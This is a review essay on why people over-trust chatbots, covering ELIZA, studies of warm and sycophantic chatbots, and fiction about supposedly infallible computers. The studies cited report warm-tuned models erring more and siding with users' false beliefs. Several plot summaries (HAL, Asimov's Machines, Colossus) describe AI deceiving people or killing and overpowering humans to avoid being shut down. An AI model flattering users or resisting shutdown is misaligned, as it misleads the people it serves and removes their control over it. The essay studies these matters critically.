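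Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, according to Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. In a more famous case, Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program, having watched him work on it for months, but she asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences to it. In 1976 he wrote that very short exposures to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers now use the term "Eliza effect" for the tendency to see understanding that isn't there in a computer's words.

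The story of the secretary is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Anyone typing something personal might want privacy, whatever they believe about the machine. The published conversations are also inexact. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares several versions of the best-known one and finds signs that someone tidied it before publication. For example, the user hopes to get along with her father in a version from March 1965, but with her mother in the published version. ELIZA also gave no information that a user could have over-trusted. Its history supports the narrower conclusion that people can become absorbed in a conversation with a program even when they know it is a program.

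### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University turned this observation into a theory called "computers are social actors". They argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers have no feelings. They reasoned that because anything that behaved socially was alive for almost all of human history, people never evolved a separate way of responding to machines that behave socially.

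Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested whether this affects how far people follow a computer's suggestions. They asked 56 students to rank 12 items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by importance for surviving in a desert. The students then exchanged information about each item with a computer and ranked the items again. The computer's ranking was a scrambled version of the student's, made so that the two differed to the same extent for every student.

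The researchers told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. These students rated its information more highly and moved their rankings closer to its ranking, although the information was identical for everyone. The reported statistics imply that the shared evaluation accounted for about 17% of the variation in how far students moved. Telling students that they and the computer were both on the "blue team" made no difference. (The review *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* nevertheless lists a shared team colour among the things that make people cooperate with a computer.)

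Nass and colleagues concluded that people treat a computer teammate much as they treat a human one. But the experiment had no human teammates, so the comparison depends on earlier studies of groups. Students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer may also have had a practical reason to agree with it.

A later experiment did not reproduce the theory's best-known result. In the original 1994 study, a computer taught people some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. People who then evaluated it on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. Nass and his colleagues interpreted the difference as politeness, since people also tend to evaluate someone more kindly when that person asks them directly. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated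 the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them, and that the effect will fade for chatbots too. That is possible, but the original study had only ten people in each group, so its result may have been due to chance. The replication was large enough to rule out a difference of the original size, though not a small one. Heyselaar also notes that people today may assume all computers are connected, so participants may have been polite on both computers.

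Chatbots may still have social influence. The computer in the 1994 experiment was deliberately designed without human touches and never referred to itself as "I". A modern chatbot calls itself "I" and replies to what the user has just written.

### The machine heuristic

People also judge automated systems by a rule of thumb about what machines are like, which S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Pennsylvania State University, calls the machine heuristic. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) distinguishes two forms of it. The positive form is the assumption that machines are more accurate and precise than humans. People can also assume that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments, which is the negative form. The study, which was about online content moderation, found that people who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines.

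The same person can hold both favorable and unfavorable beliefs about machines. *Machine heuristic* (2024) surveyed 1,129 people in three studies to develop a seven-question scale. The words associated with the heuristic included "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

An earlier experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim shows how the positive form can affect decisions. They asked 160 people to buy a plane ticket through a chat agent that was either human or a machine, and then asked whether they would give the agent their credit card number. People who strongly believed that machines are superior were more willing to give the number to the machine than to the human. For those without this belief, the kind of agent made no difference. Penn State's headline, *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, omits this qualification.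 Participants reported only what they intended to do, and trusting an agent to keep a number safe is different from trusting it to be right.

If people commonly believe that machines are both accurate and rigid, a conversational chatbot could have an unusual advantage. Users may credit it with accuracy because they know it is a machine, while its conversational manner may make them forget that they expect machines to be rigid.

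### A friendly source of false health advice

Liao and Sundar tested part of this idea in *Chat but Verify* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026). They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was either highly conversational or less so, and participants rated its credibility.

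The researchers also varied whether participants were warned about errors or could check the answers. One group had no way to check, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer before they could continue, and for a fourth group, clicking the button was optional. Combined with the two styles, this made eight groups of about 60 people each.

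Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic, the tendency to think of an assistant as mechanical and incapable of judgment, which was weaker among participants given the conversational version. In McVerry's account of the study, Sundar adds that a chatbot's reply seems tailored to the user because it addresses their exact question.

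That explanation is less certain than the effect. An earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar describes the same design and number of participants but attributes the higher trust to social presence, the feeling of being with someone. The two explanations are compatible, since an assistant that seems present probably also seems less mechanical. But the researchers did not assign participants' beliefs about the assistant, so other beliefs that changed at the same time could have caused the higher trust.

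The warning icon had no reliable effect. Only people who clicked to verify became more sceptical, and nearly half of those who had the option clicked. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, which would account for some of the difference between them and the others. Because the assistant gave only false answers, the experiment can't show how such buttons affect people's trust in true ones, which also matters in judging whether the buttons are a good remedy. It also can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or simply makes them believe everything a little more.

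A human-like face and voice may affect trust less directly. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, showed 536 people in China a video about sleep, labelled as AI-generated, with either a more or a less human-like AI presenter. The more human-like presenter gave people a stronger feeling of social presence, and people who reported more of it tended to find the presenter more credible and trust the information more. Apart from this indirect route, the type of presenter had no significant effect on trust in the information. Participants made all these ratings at the same time, so those who already trusted the information may have rated everything favourably. The videos also differed in length and wording.

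### A warm chatbot that was right half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic right. A chatbot's answer appeared with each question, and it was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could check the answers by questioning the chatbot further, clicking a button for a Google search or using any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

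About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot and the rest used a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. It opened each with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further.

| Chatbot's answers | Odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | p-value |
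|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2.1 times | 0.030 |
| Right | 1.9 times | 0.057 |
| All (separate analysis) | 1.6 times | 0.077 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if warmth had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Under the researchers' model, the ratio of odds means that a typical participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong would agree with a later wrong answer about 35% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 53% of the time with the warm one.

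In a study by Yazan and colleagues, warmth seems to have made people agree with the chatbot more in general, lowering their accuracy when it was wrong and raising it when it was right. The paper concludes instead that warmth increases over-reliance, because its effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance. Over all six questions, people with the warm chatbot were not significantly more or less accurate than the others.

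The chatbots also differed only modestly in perceived warmth. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the neutral one 4.8 on average and the warm one 5.7. Most current chatbots are friendly by default, so an experiment that compares a friendly chatbot with an effusive one may underestimate the effect of friendliness.

### Who checked the answers

The chatbot's warmth did not reliably affect whether participants checked its answers. They were also no more likely to open an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened them for none.

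Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of whether participants opened an ordinary website. The odds were about 15 times lower for someone one standard deviation above the average on a trust scale. But participants filled in the scale after the questions, as in Shaw and Nave's first study. Some who checked would have found mistakes and reported less trust as a result, so the figure probably overstates how much trust reduces checking.

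People also checked ordinary websites more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were not very good at judging this. Participants who thought a question was too hard for it did better when its answer was wrong but much worse when it was right, because they rejected good answers as well as bad ones. Those who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and trust made no significant difference to accuracy overall. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the answer was wrong, without doing reliably worse when it was right.

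Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but opening ordinary websites did not. This is a poor reason to give up on web searches, because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. Someone who searched the web could therefore easily find the same mistake.

The experiment may also miss some of the strongest over-reliance. The researchers excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, because they judged that these people had made no real effort. Some were probably careless, but quickly accepting every answer is also how an over-reliant user behaves.

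### When friendliness changes the answer

Training a model to be warm can change the content of its answers, not only their style as in that experiment. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write more warmly and tested them on tasks such as factual and medical questions. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad.

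A friendlier model can increase over-trust by being less accurate or more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which both seem to have happened. People trusted a chatbot with an extroverted personality more as a financial adviser, although its guidance was objectively worse.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth. OpenAI scaled back a version of ChatGPT in 2025 because of sycophancy. People like flattery even from simple programs, and *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* notes that users prefer computers that flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured trust directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people discussed personal conflicts with models that either did or didn't take their side.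 They trusted the sycophantic models more, rated their responses more highly and became more convinced that they were in the right.

The effect of agreement on trust depends on how friendly a chatbot already is. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) found that agreeing with users increased their trust in a reserved chatbot. When the chatbot was already friendly, agreement made it seem less authentic and lowered trust, perhaps because users notice flattery when there is too much of it.

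They are less likely to notice how little a sycophantic chatbot's agreement is worth as evidence. Suppose a user is 60% sure of something and asks a chatbot for a second opinion. If an honest chatbot agrees 90% of the time when the user is right and 20% when the user is wrong, its agreement should raise the user's confidence to 87%:

odds = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.2) = 6.75, and 6.75 / 7.75 = 0.87

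If a sycophantic chatbot agrees 95% of the time when the user is right and 80% when the user is wrong, its agreement should raise the user's confidence only from about 60% to 64%. A user who mistakes it for an honest chatbot will be overconfident by 23 percentage points. Asking the question without revealing one's view would avoid much of this problem.

### When people follow the less human adviser

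Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a psychologist who did her doctoral research there. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more human-like they thought the agent was, the less often they changed their answers. Scott-Sharoni had expected a more human-like agent to be more influential, as the evidence above suggests.

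Another experiment used moral questions, such as what to do after a restaurant undercharges for a meal. People again liked the human-like agent more but followed the robotic one more. In a third experiment, people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When the agent didn't cooperate, people became less cooperative over time with the human-like version, while their cooperation with the robotic one stayed steady. This may reflect resentment more than trust, since players don't need to believe that the other player is correct.

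The last and most realistic of the four experiments used a simulated self-driving car, and participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent. This experiment was also the closest to a safety problem, which is the main concern of Georgia Tech's advice to designers. The results therefore don't fully support the article's conclusion that "robotic beats relatable" where safety is at stake.

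The article attributes the preference for robotic agents to automation bias, which it defines as seeing machines as more objective than humans. In Sundar's terms, this is the positive machine heuristic. An agent that seems human may lose some of the authority people give to machines.

Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Chatbots as decision aids*, found a similar pattern when people thought they were dealing with a human. In this French experiment, 48 people answered 20 questions about wilderness survival over a messaging app. Half believed their assistant was a chatbot called COCCO, and half believed it was a researcher called Hugo. An experimenter actually sent the messages in both cases. On about half of the questions, the assistant contradicted the participant's answer, whether or not that answer was right, and sometimes added a hint.

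| After the assistant contradicted them | Changed answer, "chatbot" | Changed answer, "human" |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 50% | 12.8% |
| Hint given automatically | 72.6% | 47% |
| All contradictions, including requested hints | 63.7% | 31% |

The gap was widest when the assistant gave no reason. The two groups gave similar ratings of how much the assistant had influenced them, so people seem not to have noticed the gap.

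However, the assistants differed in more than name. COCCO replied in about 2 seconds and Hugo in about 12, COCCO's wording was more uniform, and Hugo's profile identified him as one of the researchers running the experiment. Participants might suspect that a researcher was testing whether they would give in, but when a quiz program questions an answer, they may assume it has marked the answer wrong. Each group also had only 24 people, so a few who always gave in could have changed the percentages substantially.

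Another possible explanation is that explaining their answers to a human may have made participants more committed to them. Participants sent Hugo 75 messages justifying their answers and COCCO only 4, and they expressed doubt in 61 messages to Hugo and 15 to COCCO. They mostly just confirmed or replaced their answers when talking to the chatbot, instead of discussing them as they did with the human.

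### Rival routes to trust, or different tasks?

The experiments don't fit well with the idea that people prefer a machine for facts and calculations and something more human for matters of taste, feeling or morality, although the two forms of the machine heuristic seem to predict this preference. People believed the factual claim about ginger and chemotherapy more when it came from the more conversational assistant, and they followed the robotic agent more on the moral question of the restaurant bill.

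Another possibility is that human-likeness improves what people say about a chatbot but not what they do. This fits Georgia Tech's results, where liking and behaviour diverged, and Liao and Sundar measured only ratings. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people's answers moved towards the warm chatbot's, so this can't be the full explanation.

The studies also differ in whether people had already committed themselves to an answer.

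| Study | What varied | Had people already answered? | Effect of the more human-like version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sundar | Conversational style | No | False information more credible |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth of wording | No | More agreement with wrong answers |
| Georgia Tech, trivia | How human the agent seemed | Yes | Fewer changed answers |
| Amiot and colleagues | "Human" or "chatbot" assistant | Yes | Fewer changed answers |

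The effect of a human-like manner may depend on whether people have already given their own answer. If they haven't, they have no earlier answer to defend, and a friendly manner may remove a reason to doubt the advice. People who have already answered must admit a mistake in order to follow advice that contradicts them. They may feel free to disagree with a human-like adviser as an equal, but assume that a machine has checked the facts. This would explain all four results, but the studies' designs differ so much that the fit could be a coincidence. A good test would use the same warm and neutral chatbots on the same questions, and have half of the participants answer before seeing the advice.

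Liao and Sundar found that conversation weakened the belief that machines lack judgment, and a chatbot that sounds friendly but still seems like an accurate machine could be trusted for both qualities. Georgia Tech's results suggest that beyond some point, a more human manner reduces the chatbot's authority. That point probably varies by user, since people differ in how strongly they believe machines are accurate.

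If it does matter whether people form an answer before or after consulting a chatbot, friendliness does the most harm in ordinary use, because people often ask before they have an answer. A friendly chatbot would also be less effective at correcting someone who had already made up their mind, even when the chatbot was right.

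## Infallible computers in fiction and what they teach audiences to expect

Most people had met talking computers in films and books before they used a chatbot, and stories about machines that answer questions are much older than computers. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, medieval rumour held that the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste had made a bronze head that could answer any question. The stories ended in mishaps and the destruction of the head. Their moral, according to the report, was that mortals should not have such power, which is a different worry from whether the head's answers were true.

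Stories like these might be one source of the perfect automation schema, the belief that automated systems perform almost without error. For that to be true, fiction would have to show infallible machines often enough for audiences to notice, and audiences would have to expect the same of real machines.

### Four machines that were supposed to be infallible

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. They come to worship it as "omnipotent" and "eternal". When the music develops a strange noise and the bathwater starts to smell, they complain to a committee and then get used to the faults. A lecturer called Vashti laughs when her son warns her that the Machine is stopping. When it does stop, she and her son die along with the people around them.

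Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes a future in which four giant computers, called the Machines, plan the world's economy. Small problems appear, including a steel surplus and delays to a canal in Mexico. Stephen Byerley, head of the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines already account for this disobedience. They are causing the failures on purpose so that their opponents lose influential jobs, because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without the Machines.

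In the *Star Trek* episode "Court Martial" (1967), Captain Kirk is tried over the apparent death of Ben Finney, a records officer who was in a pod on the outside of the ship when Kirk jettisoned the pod during a storm. Kirk remembers waiting until the ship was on red alert, but the computer's log shows him pressing the button too early. The court presumes that the log is accurate, as English courts have presumed about computer evidence, and gives Kirk's word little weight against it. Spock, the first officer, then beats the ship's computer at chess five times. He programmed it himself and should have managed no better than a draw, so someone must have tampered with it. The culprit is Finney, who is alive, hiding on the ship and holding an old grudge against Kirk.

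The most famous of these machines is HAL 9000, which runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL tells a television interviewer that the computers of its series are "foolproof and incapable of error". It then predicts that a part of the ship's antenna system will fail within 72 hours. The astronauts examine the part and find nothing wrong, and an identical computer on Earth indicates that HAL is mistaken. HAL replies that the discrepancy "can only be attributable to human error". After the two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills one of them and three crew members in hibernation, and the survivor shuts it down.

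### Warnings and endorsements

Asimov's story comes closest to endorsing the belief that machines don't make mistakes. Every apparent error by the Machines turns out to be correct at a deeper level. A reader who adopted Calvin's reasoning could never discover that a Machine was wrong, because any bad result might be part of its plan. Byerley finds her conclusion horrible, and she answers that it may be wonderful. They disagree about the loss of human control, but both accept that the Machines are right about the economy.

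"Court Martial" looks more like a warning, though a viewer could reasonably conclude from it that computers are reliable as long as nobody interferes with them. Kirk's lawyer, who prefers books to computers, pleads for "humanity, fading in the shadow of the machine", and the computer record is false. But a resentful human with access to the records caused the error, and Spock's chess games prove the record false only if an untampered computer plays without mistakes.

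*2001* treats HAL's boast with irony, but the film leaves unclear whether HAL made a mistake or invented the fault. HAL kills the astronaut who goes out to put the part back, so nobody learns whether it would have failed. In the 1984 sequel, *2010*, HAL's designer blames the people who ordered it to conceal the purpose of the mission. This makes HAL's claim about human error partly true, though not in the way HAL meant.

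"The Machine Stops" is the clearest warning of the four, because no saboteur or secret order causes the failure. It is also the most realistic about how people respond to faults. Forster's characters can hear and smell that something is wrong, but they lower their standards and keep their faith in the Machine.

### Do hopeful and fearful stories agree about competence?

Hopeful and fearful stories about AI may both assume that the machine is competent and has its facts right, even when its aims are bad. The Royal Society's report lends this some support. It draws on four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 participants, including scientists, literary scholars and journalists, and concludes that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend to be either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. It treats the extreme fears as the reverse of the extreme hopes.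 For example, people hope that AI will free them from work and fear that it will make them obsolete, and both outcomes require a machine that does the work well.

The report also cites an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. When a story is about who controls the machine, the writer can take the machine's competence for granted.

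In *Untold AI video*, Noessel ranked films and series by how well their messages matched the recommendations in real manifestos about AI, and then by critics' ratings. In the descriptions of the ten highest-ranked titles, the danger comes from a machine's goals or from the people who control it. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer merges with another one, forces humanity to obey and defeats an attempt to stop it. None of the ten descriptions mentions a machine that is simply mistaken about a fact. The ranking favoured titles that matched experts' concerns about powerful AI, so the list is not a fair sample of the genre. But even Noessel's summary of *2001*, in which HAL kills most of the crew to protect its mission, omits the disputed fault report.

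Two of the many counterexamples appear in Asimov's *I, Robot*, the same book as "The Evitable Conflict". In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people whatever will spare their feelings, and it falsely assures Calvin that a colleague loves her. In "Reason", a robot on a space station argues fluently that the station's power source created it and that Earth does not exist. Nobody can talk it out of this, but it operates the station perfectly. Asimov wrote both stories in the early 1940s, and they describe sycophancy and confident error better than most later films do.

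In other stories, computers make ordinary mistakes and people refuse to notice them. In Gordon Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), a series of computer errors turns a billing dispute with a book club into a death sentence for the kidnapping and murder of Robert Louis Stevenson. In the film *WarGames* (1983), officers mistake a computer's simulation of a Soviet attack for a real one. In *Brazil* (1985), an insect falls into a printer and changes the name on an arrest warrant, and an innocent man dies. In Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* novels, the publishers of an electronic guidebook insist that "The Guide is definitive. Reality is frequently inaccurate."

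The most famous stories therefore tend to share this assumption, but not every story in the genre does. Several of the counterexamples are satires, perhaps because a machine that is often wrong is more funny than frightening, whereas an evil but capable machine makes a good opponent. The most common problem with real chatbots is a plausible false answer that nobody notices, which is especially hard to dramatise because the audience has to notice the error for there to be a story.

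### Cultivation theory

Cultivation theory is the main academic account of how fiction could change what people expect. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the influence of television. They argued that years of similar portrayals, rather than any single programme, gradually shape a viewer's idea of what the world is like. Someone who watches a lot of crime television, for instance, may come to overestimate how common violence is. Later researchers applied the idea to particular genres, because two people who watch the same amount of television may differ greatly in how often they see robots.

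If famous stories do agree that AI is competent, the theory predicts that heavy viewers will be noticeably more confident in its abilities than light viewers. Films' influence on whether people fear AI should partly cancel out, because they show it as both friend and enemy. Most research has looked for effects on fear or support rather than on confidence in AI's abilities.

A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 tested the genre version of the theory on two technologies that do not yet exist: uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support both. The strongest association was with support for mind uploading, which rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale for each step up a four-step viewing scale. Frequent science fiction viewers were also somewhat more likely to think that people would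 learn to transform other planets, but not reliably more likely to think that they would learn to upload minds. Overall television and film viewing made no significant difference. Many stories about mind uploading are frightening, so the results do not suggest that such stories simply produce opposition.

However, the survey took place at a single point in time, so the associations may exist because people who are already enthusiastic about technology choose to watch science fiction. The survey also covered technologies that nobody can try, so respondents had less experience to weigh against fiction than they would with chatbots.

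### What surveys of viewers found

Fear of AI, belief in its abilities and trust in a particular answer are easy to confuse but can vary independently. One person may fear AI because they think it is extremely capable, while another who thinks it could never take over the world may still copy its answer about a drug dose.

The clearest evidence of a link between science fiction and attitudes toward AI concerns fear. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, describes a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Liang and Lee. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, and the relationship was moderate. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by Young and Carpenter, science fiction fans were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Viewers of frightening franchises such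 as *Terminator* opposed them more than viewers of *Star Trek* did.

*Scary Robots* surveyed the British public more directly about hopeful and fearful stories. According to Pintér, only two of its eight scenarios, a life without work and immortality, produced more excitement than anxiety. The survey measured how people felt about these ideas but did not test whether fiction was the reason.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, came closer to measuring belief in AI's abilities. They surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. About half thought AI could think logically and solve problems, 19% thought it could take over the world, and 7% thought it could feel emotion. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe it could take over the world.

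The differences were larger when the researchers asked whether entertainment depicts AI realistically. The percentages below come from the counts in their paper and exclude people with no opinion on realism.

| Belief | Thought screen AI realistic | Thought it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
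| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

(The first two rows also leave out people who gave a neutral answer about the belief itself.)

Nader and colleagues report that people who thought screen AI realistic were "nearly 4 times more likely" to imagine a relationship with an AI. That figure is an odds ratio. The share of people who imagined one was 2.7 times as high. The difference between the two groups on AI taking over the world is small enough to be chance. The paper gives a p-value of 0.005, but the counts for these two groups alone imply about 0.19. The researchers may have included people with no opinion in their test.

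The last two rows are harder to explain as an effect of films. People who found on-screen AI realistic were less likely to believe that AI could replace jobs or run surveillance, both of which it can plausibly do. Perhaps they were thinking of robots rather than software. The direction of influence is also unclear, since someone who already imagines loving an AI has more reason to find *Her* realistic.

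None of these questions measured trust in an answer. The one about whether AI can think logically comes closest, but the paper does not report whether responses to it were related to the perceived realism of films.

### Following the same people over time

Interviewing the same people twice can help separate media's influence on them from their prior tastes. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and interviewed 1,205 of them again about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

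Watching science fiction did not predict support in the first survey or a change in support by the second. Each step up the viewing scale was associated with a change of 0.02 points, well within the margin of error. Following technology news had a larger association, of 0.10 points per step.

The researchers did find that the link between watching science fiction and later support depended on other habits. Viewing tended to go with growing support among people who followed technology news, but with falling support among people who often discussed technology with family, friends or co-workers. The results imply that each step up in viewing predicts a rise of about 0.2 points for someone who follows technology news almost daily but rarely discusses technology, and a fall of about 0.25 for someone with the opposite habits. These are extreme cases, and all such combinations of viewing with other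 habits together explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later attitudes.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly favourable news coverage gives viewers a way to interpret what they have seen. Conversation may instead reinforce the frightening examples. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not record what people had watched or talked about.

It did ask what first came to mind when people thought about AI, and 11% mentioned science fiction. Only ten people, about one in 200, named HAL or *2001*, while 35 named *Terminator* or its computer, Skynet. So if fiction teaches people that computers are infallible, most of them did not learn it by remembering HAL's boast.

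### Sixty students in Budapest

Comparing frequent and infrequent viewers can underestimate the influence of fiction if people pick up its ideas without watching it. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, found signs of this in interviews with 60 non-STEM students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

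Vicsek and Pinter asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, and separately asked what they expected to happen. The bad futures were vivid and often came from films, while the good ones were vaguer and closer to the present, with smart homes and robots that washed the dishes. The researchers call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

The students expected more moderate futures than the ones they imagined. Six considered science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two considered it highly realistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated real problems and placed the most dramatic events 100 to 200 years away. A few became more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

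The first 30 interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the rest in 2024 and 2025. Students in the second group relied less on films and more on their own experience with chatbots. The two groups contained different people, so the change may have other causes, but daily use of a technology probably weakens the influence of stories about it.

Vicsek and Pinter's findings suggest a way fiction could indirectly affect trust in chatbots, though they did not study that trust. A person who associates the risks of AI with killer robots in the distant future may not think of a wrong voting deadline from a chatbot as one of those risks. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts similarly complained that the dominant stories distract the public from what the technology can currently do. That is their opinion, and the interviews in Budapest are too few to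 confirm it.

Robert Pinter, one of the two researchers, also wrote the Hungarian review. It concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects depend heavily on context. It describes British focus groups from 2008 in which people discussing new technologies often referred to science fiction ironically, as shorthand for an idea rather than as evidence. The review also notes that experiments and long-term studies are scarce.

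### Trust in a particular answer

No one seems to have published an experiment that exposed people to fiction about AI and then measured whether they followed a chatbot's wrong answers.

| Study | People | What it measured | Link with fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Lee, in Pintér | 1,541 Americans | Fear of robots and AI | More fear among frequent viewers |
| Young and Carpenter, in Pintér | 1,000 Americans | Opposition to autonomous weapons | More opposition among fans |
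| Nader and colleagues | 1,222 Americans | Beliefs about abilities, and optimism | Varied by belief |
| Brewer and colleagues | 1,936 Americans, 1,205 of them twice | Support for AI | None from viewing alone |
| Vicsek and Pinter | 60 students in Budapest | Imagined and expected futures | Strong for imagined futures, weaker for expected ones |

Some researchers have nevertheless blamed fiction for over-trust. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) studied why people believe an AI's predictions about their own behaviour. Citing earlier work, it argues that popular stories about all-knowing or highly rational AI give people unrealistic ideas, but its own results concern other influences. People were more likely to believe the predictions if they held paranormal beliefs or had positive attitudes towards AI, and these mattered more than familiarity with the technology.

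The closest evidence on trust in a real machine concerns robots. According to *Optimus Primed*, people who felt more sympathy for good robot characters in fiction also tended to trust an actual robot more. The paper suggests that people with no experience of robots use fictional characters as examples of what robots are like. Another possible explanation is that warm-hearted people more readily sympathise with characters and trust robots, without either causing the other. Trusting a robot in general is also different from believing a particular claim it makes.

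Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports on an experiment in which researchers told people that a mental health chatbot was caring, manipulative or neither before they used it. These descriptions shaped what people thought of the chatbot afterwards. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, told ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that science fiction about AI companions had partly inspired the study. But the participants heard a description of the chatbot they were about to use, which is much more specific than a film they saw years ago.

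In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched a short video presenting language models as companions, machines or tools, or saw no video. Those who saw the companion video attributed more thought and emotion to the models. The machine and tool videos changed attitudes, such as trust in the models' output or confidence in using them, but not beliefs about the models' minds. This supports treating belief in AI minds separately from trust in AI output, since a story could make AI seem more conscious without making its answers seem more reliable. A follow-up with 604 people looked at their behaviour when using language models, but its videos were also presentations rather than fiction.

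A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch an episode in which a computer is reliably right, one in which it makes mistakes, or one without computers. Everyone would then answer questions with the help of a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. The researchers could compare how often each group accepted its right and wrong answers, and ideally repeat the comparison some weeks later. The experiment would still measure only the effect of one episode, while cultivation theory is about years of viewing.

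### How long an expectation from fiction could last

If fiction does give people an initial expectation, its effect on their later trust depends on how firmly they hold it. A simple model treats the expectation as equivalent to a number of past answers:

expected accuracy = (imagined right answers + observed right answers) / (all imagined answers + all observed answers)

Suppose two users each expect a chatbot to be right 99% of the time, then check 20 answers and find 15 of them right. If the first user's initial expectation is as firm as one based on 100 earlier answers, that user now expects the chatbot to be right 95% of the time, because (99 + 15) / 120 = 0.95. If the second user's is only as firm as one based on 10 answers, the figure falls to 83%, because (9.9 + 15) / 30 = 0.83. A survey of people's beliefs about AI can't distinguish these users before they check any answers, because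 both would give the same response.

Another assumption of the model is that users notice mistakes. If each user spotted only one of the five errors, they would count 19 of 20 answers as right and expect accuracies of about 98% and 96%. An expectation from fiction would then survive because little in the user's experience contradicted it, as with Forster's characters before the music went wrong.

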